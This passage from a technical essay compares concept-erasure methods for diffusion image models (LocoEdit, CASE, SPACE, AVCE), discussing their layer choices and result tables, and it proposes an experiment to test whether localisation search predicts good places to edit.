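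If trained blocks can cancel what other blocks add, a successful edit is weak evidence that the concept was located in the trained blocks. A block that contributes little to the style could then also be a good place to edit, as long as its output can counteract the style, but the search would probably not rank such a block highly.

### A located layer where the edit fails

A search can find the layers that control a concept even when editing those layers fails, as happened with DeepFloyd IF. Basu and colleagues used LocoGen to find layers that control the styles of Van Gogh and Monet, but when they applied LocoEdit to those layers, the model produced images without sensible content. They show this for Van Gogh and report similar results for objects and facts.

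They suggest that LocoEdit suits CLIP better than DeepFloyd's T5 because the two text encoders distribute information across tokens differently. In CLIP, each token's vector depends only on that token and earlier ones. In "a house in the style of Van Gogh", the vector for "house" therefore contains nothing about the artist, and much of that information is in the last token of his name, the only token LocoEdit uses to compute its change. T5 has no such restriction, so the vectors for "house" and "style" may also contain information about Van Gogh, which would remain if only the last token were redirected. Redirecting every token could destroy too much of the prompt.

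The hypothesis is plausible, and PixArt-α provides some indirect support. It also uses T5, yet Zarei and colleagues removed styles from it by fine-tuning a few blocks. Fine-tuning uses the whole prompt, so it doesn't matter which token contains the information. T5 evidently doesn't prevent local edits in general, and the problem may be limited to formulas that rely on one token.

But if the edit had missed some of the information about Van Gogh, as the hypothesis says, we would expect a recognisable picture that still looks like a Van Gogh. The images have no sensible content, which suggests that the edit changed too much. One possible reason follows from the formula for uM. If the token vectors in T5 overlap heavily, redirecting "Gogh" would shift every token in the prompt, including "house". Measuring these overlaps in both encoders would be a quick check.

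LocoEdit's failure on DeepFloyd doesn't show that LocoGen found the wrong layers, because a prompt swap worked at these layers. The swap replaces all the token vectors with those of a properly encoded neutral prompt. Applying LocoEdit to DeepFloyd's other layers would help to explain the failure. If it fails at every layer, the formula is at fault, but if it works at some layers that LocoGen ranked low, the search was a poor guide to where to edit.

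### Editing every cross-attention layer

A researcher can also avoid the choice and edit the whole cross-attention pathway. The main objection is that this puts other concepts at risk, but one can protect those concepts directly. Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*, do this with a method called CASE, which edits all 16 cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5. For Van Gogh, it has four steps:

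1. Write six short prompts, such as "art by Van Gogh", and six for each of nine other artists to be preserved.
2. Generate images from ten starting noises in ten denoising steps. At each layer and step, record the cross-attention output, averaged over image positions. This gives 600 vectors per layer for Van Gogh and 5,400 for the other artists.
3. At each layer, find the main directions in each set of vectors, keeping enough of them to account for 95% of the variance.
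4. Remove Van Gogh's directions from the key and value matrices, except where this would change the directions of the other artists.

Let P_F be the projection onto the directions to forget and P_R the projection onto those to retain. The new matrix at each layer is

$$W=E\hat W,\qquad E=I-P_F(I-P_R)$$

If a vector x consists entirely of retained directions, then (I − P_R)x is zero and Ex = x, so the edit doesn't change it. CASE edits every layer, but the edit differs between layers because each layer's projections come from its own activations.

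The directions come from cross-attention outputs, which are weighted averages of value vectors, so they are a natural guide for changing the value matrix. It is less clear why they should apply to the key matrix. Keys are matched against the image's queries, and a direction that represents Van Gogh among the values might not represent him among the keys. Moon and colleagues change both matrices and do not report results for either one alone.

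They measured how often a detector still recognised the target in 10,000 varied prompts, and how often it recognised nine related concepts that the model should retain. The table averages over three artists, three cartoon or film characters and three celebrities:

| Method | Artists: target | Artists: retained | Characters: target | Characters: retained | Celebrities: target | Celebrities: retained |
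|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 65.5% | 63.6% | 85.5% | 66.3% | 68.5% | 62.1% |
| UCE | 37.2% | 14.0% | 1.1% | 48.2% | 0.2% | 47.4% |
| CASE | 20.7% | 60.1% | 7.7% | 59.8% | 10.2% | 60.7% |

Editing every layer can evidently leave related concepts mostly intact. Recognition of the retained artists' styles fell by only 3.5 percentage points with CASE, but by almost 50 with UCE. Both methods change the keys and values throughout the network, so the number of layers edited can't explain the difference.

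In a further test, the choice of direction made a large difference even though the layers stayed the same. Moon and colleagues edited all 16 layers with directions taken from either the text encoder or the activations. The detector recognised the target in 39.2% of images with the text encoder directions and 13.9% with the activation directions, while retention was almost the same (61.3% and 60.6%). If someone compared two blocks using a poor direction, both might therefore look like bad places to edit.

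The retained artists provide much of the protection for other concepts that LocoEdit gets by editing only a few layers. In a test on Pikachu, CASE without retained concepts removed him almost completely but substantially damaged other characters. Retention improved as Moon and colleagues added concepts to protect, and mostly levelled off at nine. A researcher needs to know what to protect, though, and for nudity Moon and colleagues used no retained concepts. The score for preserving nearby concepts then fell from 60.9% to 40.2%.

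Editing all layers also does more damage to other concepts when there are many to remove. Moon and colleagues erased up to 100 artistic styles together, again without retained concepts. The CLIP score for styles they did not intend to erase fell from 25.11 after erasing one style to 21.56 after 50 and 19.59 after 100. Distributing the edits over different blocks might reduce this damage, which would be a good reason to localise, but CASE has no version that does so. Moon and colleagues varied the directions, the number of denoising steps and the starting noises, but not which layers they edited.

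### Choosing weights instead of blocks

Novello and Tonello keep the whole cross-attention pathway in play but let the optimisation decide which weights matter. They observe that UCE works less well on SDXL, and attribute this to the much larger number of key and value weights, over which UCE makes many tiny changes. Their method, SPACE, adds a penalty to UCE's objective:

$$\min_W\ \mathcal L_{UCE}(W)+\lambda\sum_{i,j}|w_{ij}|$$

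In each iteration, the method takes a small step that lowers UCE's objective. The penalty then moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. After about 1,000 iterations, 80–90% of the cross-attention weights are exactly zero, and the file of edited weights for SDXL shrinks from 630 to 188 megabytes.

The penalty applies to the weights themselves, not to the difference between old and new weights, so the method switches off most of the pathway and leaves the model with only the remainder. This is closer to the opposite of automatic localisation. A penalty on the change, |w − ŵ|, would leave most weights as they were and concentrate the edit on a few, whose positions would themselves be a localisation result.

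The results on SDXL show the risk. These are CLIP scores for each style after erasing Van Gogh alone:

| Method | Van Gogh | Monet | Picasso | Hokusai | Warhol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited SDXL | 33.81 | 33.67 | 34.06 | 32.49 | 35.53 |
| UCE | 33.56 | 33.60 | 33.68 | 32.45 | 35.52 |
| SPACE | 30.00 | 31.88 | 27.85 | 31.70 | 30.99 |

UCE hardly removed Van Gogh's style. SPACE removed much more, but it lowered Picasso's score by 6.21 points and Van Gogh's by only 3.81. Warhol's score also fell more than Van Gogh's. Novello and Tonello call this the best trade-off among the methods they compared, but that is hard to accept for this example. Picasso's score fell much less when they erased Van Gogh and Monet together, so the damage may depend heavily on the particular set of concepts.

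### When the prompt is not the only way in

All the edits so far, apart from fine-tuning, which updates whole blocks, change how the network responds to text. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *No Concept Escapes the Audit* that such edits leave much of a concept in the model. To audit an edited model, they insert a latent containing the concept, such as a half-finished golf ball, at an intermediate denoising step and check whether the model completes it. Models edited with methods that blocked many hostile prompts often still completed the picture.

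Their own method, AVCE, edits both cross-attention and self-attention. The self-attention part needs a direction that represents the concept in the image, since these layers receive no text. To find it, Deng and colleagues run the network with the concept's prompt and with an empty prompt, and see where the cross-attention output changes most. They average the self-attention inputs over the image, giving those positions the most weight. For a single concept, the resulting vector v changes the key and value matrices to

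$$W_{sa}=\hat W_{sa}\,(I+\kappa\,vv^T)^{-1}$$

This divides the response to the direction v by 1 + κ‖v‖² and leaves the response to perpendicular directions unchanged. If κ‖v‖² is 4, a fifth of the response to v remains. However, v is an average of the inputs, not of the difference between the two runs, so it may also contain features common to most images. AVCE then fine-tunes both kinds of attention, with extra terms to protect unrelated prompts.

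Deng and colleagues report results for removing several objects from SDXL. STEREO, an earlier method, searches for prompt vectors that revive a concept and then trains the model against them.

| Measure | SDXL | STEREO | AVCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects still recognised | 87.23% | 72.15% | 8.15% |
| Success of one prompt attack (Ring-A-Bell) | 99.2% | 68.2% | 14.5% |
| Concept found by the audit (lower is better) | | 0.62 | 0.18 |
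| FID | 11.92 | 15.02 | 14.87 |

The difference is large, and the two methods reduce image quality by about the same amount. But AVCE also differs from STEREO in how it searches for weak points, its formulas and its fine-tuning, so we can't tell from these scores how much the self-attention edit contributed. AVCE also uses a form of the audit's signal during training, which gives it an advantage in the audit. Its main experiments compare complete methods, not subsets of layers.

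It is also debatable whether completing a half-finished golf ball shows that the model has retained the concept. A denoising network learns to sharpen whatever is in the latent, so it might complete a white sphere with faint dimples using only what it has learned about surfaces and light in general. The audit is most relevant when users can supply a starting image, because the concept can then enter through the image instead of the prompt.

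The best place to edit depends on what the edit has to prevent. If people can only type prompts, the layers where the text enters are reasonable candidates. If they can also supply images, the blocks that continue a concept matter too, and a search that swaps prompts may miss them. *Finding DoRI* raised a similar concern about memorised images. Very different activation patterns could bring these images back, so an edit that blocks one pattern at one layer may leave the others.

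Editing all the cross-attention layers doesn't block every prompt that can produce the concept either. In Moon and colleagues' tests with nudity, an attack that searches for effective prompts recovered the concept in 99.2% of cases after UCE and in 34.7% after CASE. An edit to only two layers leaves 14 that still process the original text, so it could be even more vulnerable, especially if some of those 14 can generate the concept in place of the edited ones.

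### An experiment that would decide

A direct test would score every candidate place twice, once by localisation and once by editing, and check whether the scores agree. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is convenient for this because it has six cross-attention layers of the same width around the middle of the U-Net, and both of LocoGen's windows are among them. Every pair of these layers has the same number of key and value weights, so the test can compare the pair that LocoGen selects with the 14 other pairs.

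For each pair p, the researcher would run the prompt swap and record the loss of the concept, L(p). Then they would apply the same edit at a range of strengths, and find the retention R_a(p) at the strength that removes a fixed share of the concept, such as 90%. The quantity of interest is the rank correlation

$$\rho=\mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{rank}\,L(p),\ \mathrm{rank}\,R_a(p)\big)$$

A correlation near 1 would mean the search is a good guide to where to edit. With only 15 pairs, a correlation below about 0.5 could easily arise by chance, so the test should cover many concepts. Some pairs may not reach 90% removal at any strength, and these should count as failures instead of dropping out of the comparison.

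The experiment also needs an edit to all 16 layers, tuned just as carefully. Different outcomes would support different practices:

| Outcome | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The located pair beats most other pairs and the edit to all layers | The search finds a good place to edit |
| The located pair is no better than the others, but most pairs beat the edit to all layers | Editing fewer layers helps, and their location matters little |
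| The edit to all layers is at least as good as the located pair | Protecting other concepts directly may make the search unnecessary |
| The best pair changes with the type of edit | A search has to match the edit that follows it |

To test the last possibility, the researcher would repeat the experiment with CASE's directions and with fine-tuning. LocoEdit alone would be too easy a test, because it is so similar to the prompt swap that the two should agree about removal almost by construction. Including the losses from single-layer ablation would show whether another search predicts the best place to edit more accurately.

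At 200 images for each of eight strengths, the 15 pairs require 24,000 images per concept. The search and the edit to all layers bring the total to about 27,000 images, which would take a day and a half on one graphics card at five seconds per image. Twenty concepts would take about a month on that card, or a few days on ten cards.

The same idea works for Zarei and colleagues' fine-tuning in PixArt-α. There are 98,280 ways to choose five blocks out of 28, which is too many to test, but 20 random sets would be enough for a first answer. If location made no difference, the located set would rank first among the 21 about 5% of the time. Roughly two-thirds of random sets contain at least one of the five located blocks, so some controls should deliberately exclude all five. Training all 21 sets for 30 artists would take 630 runs of 200 steps each. The final scores should cover ordinary prompts,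 hostile prompts and inserted latents, because the pair or set of blocks that looks best on ordinary prompts may be the easiest to bypass.
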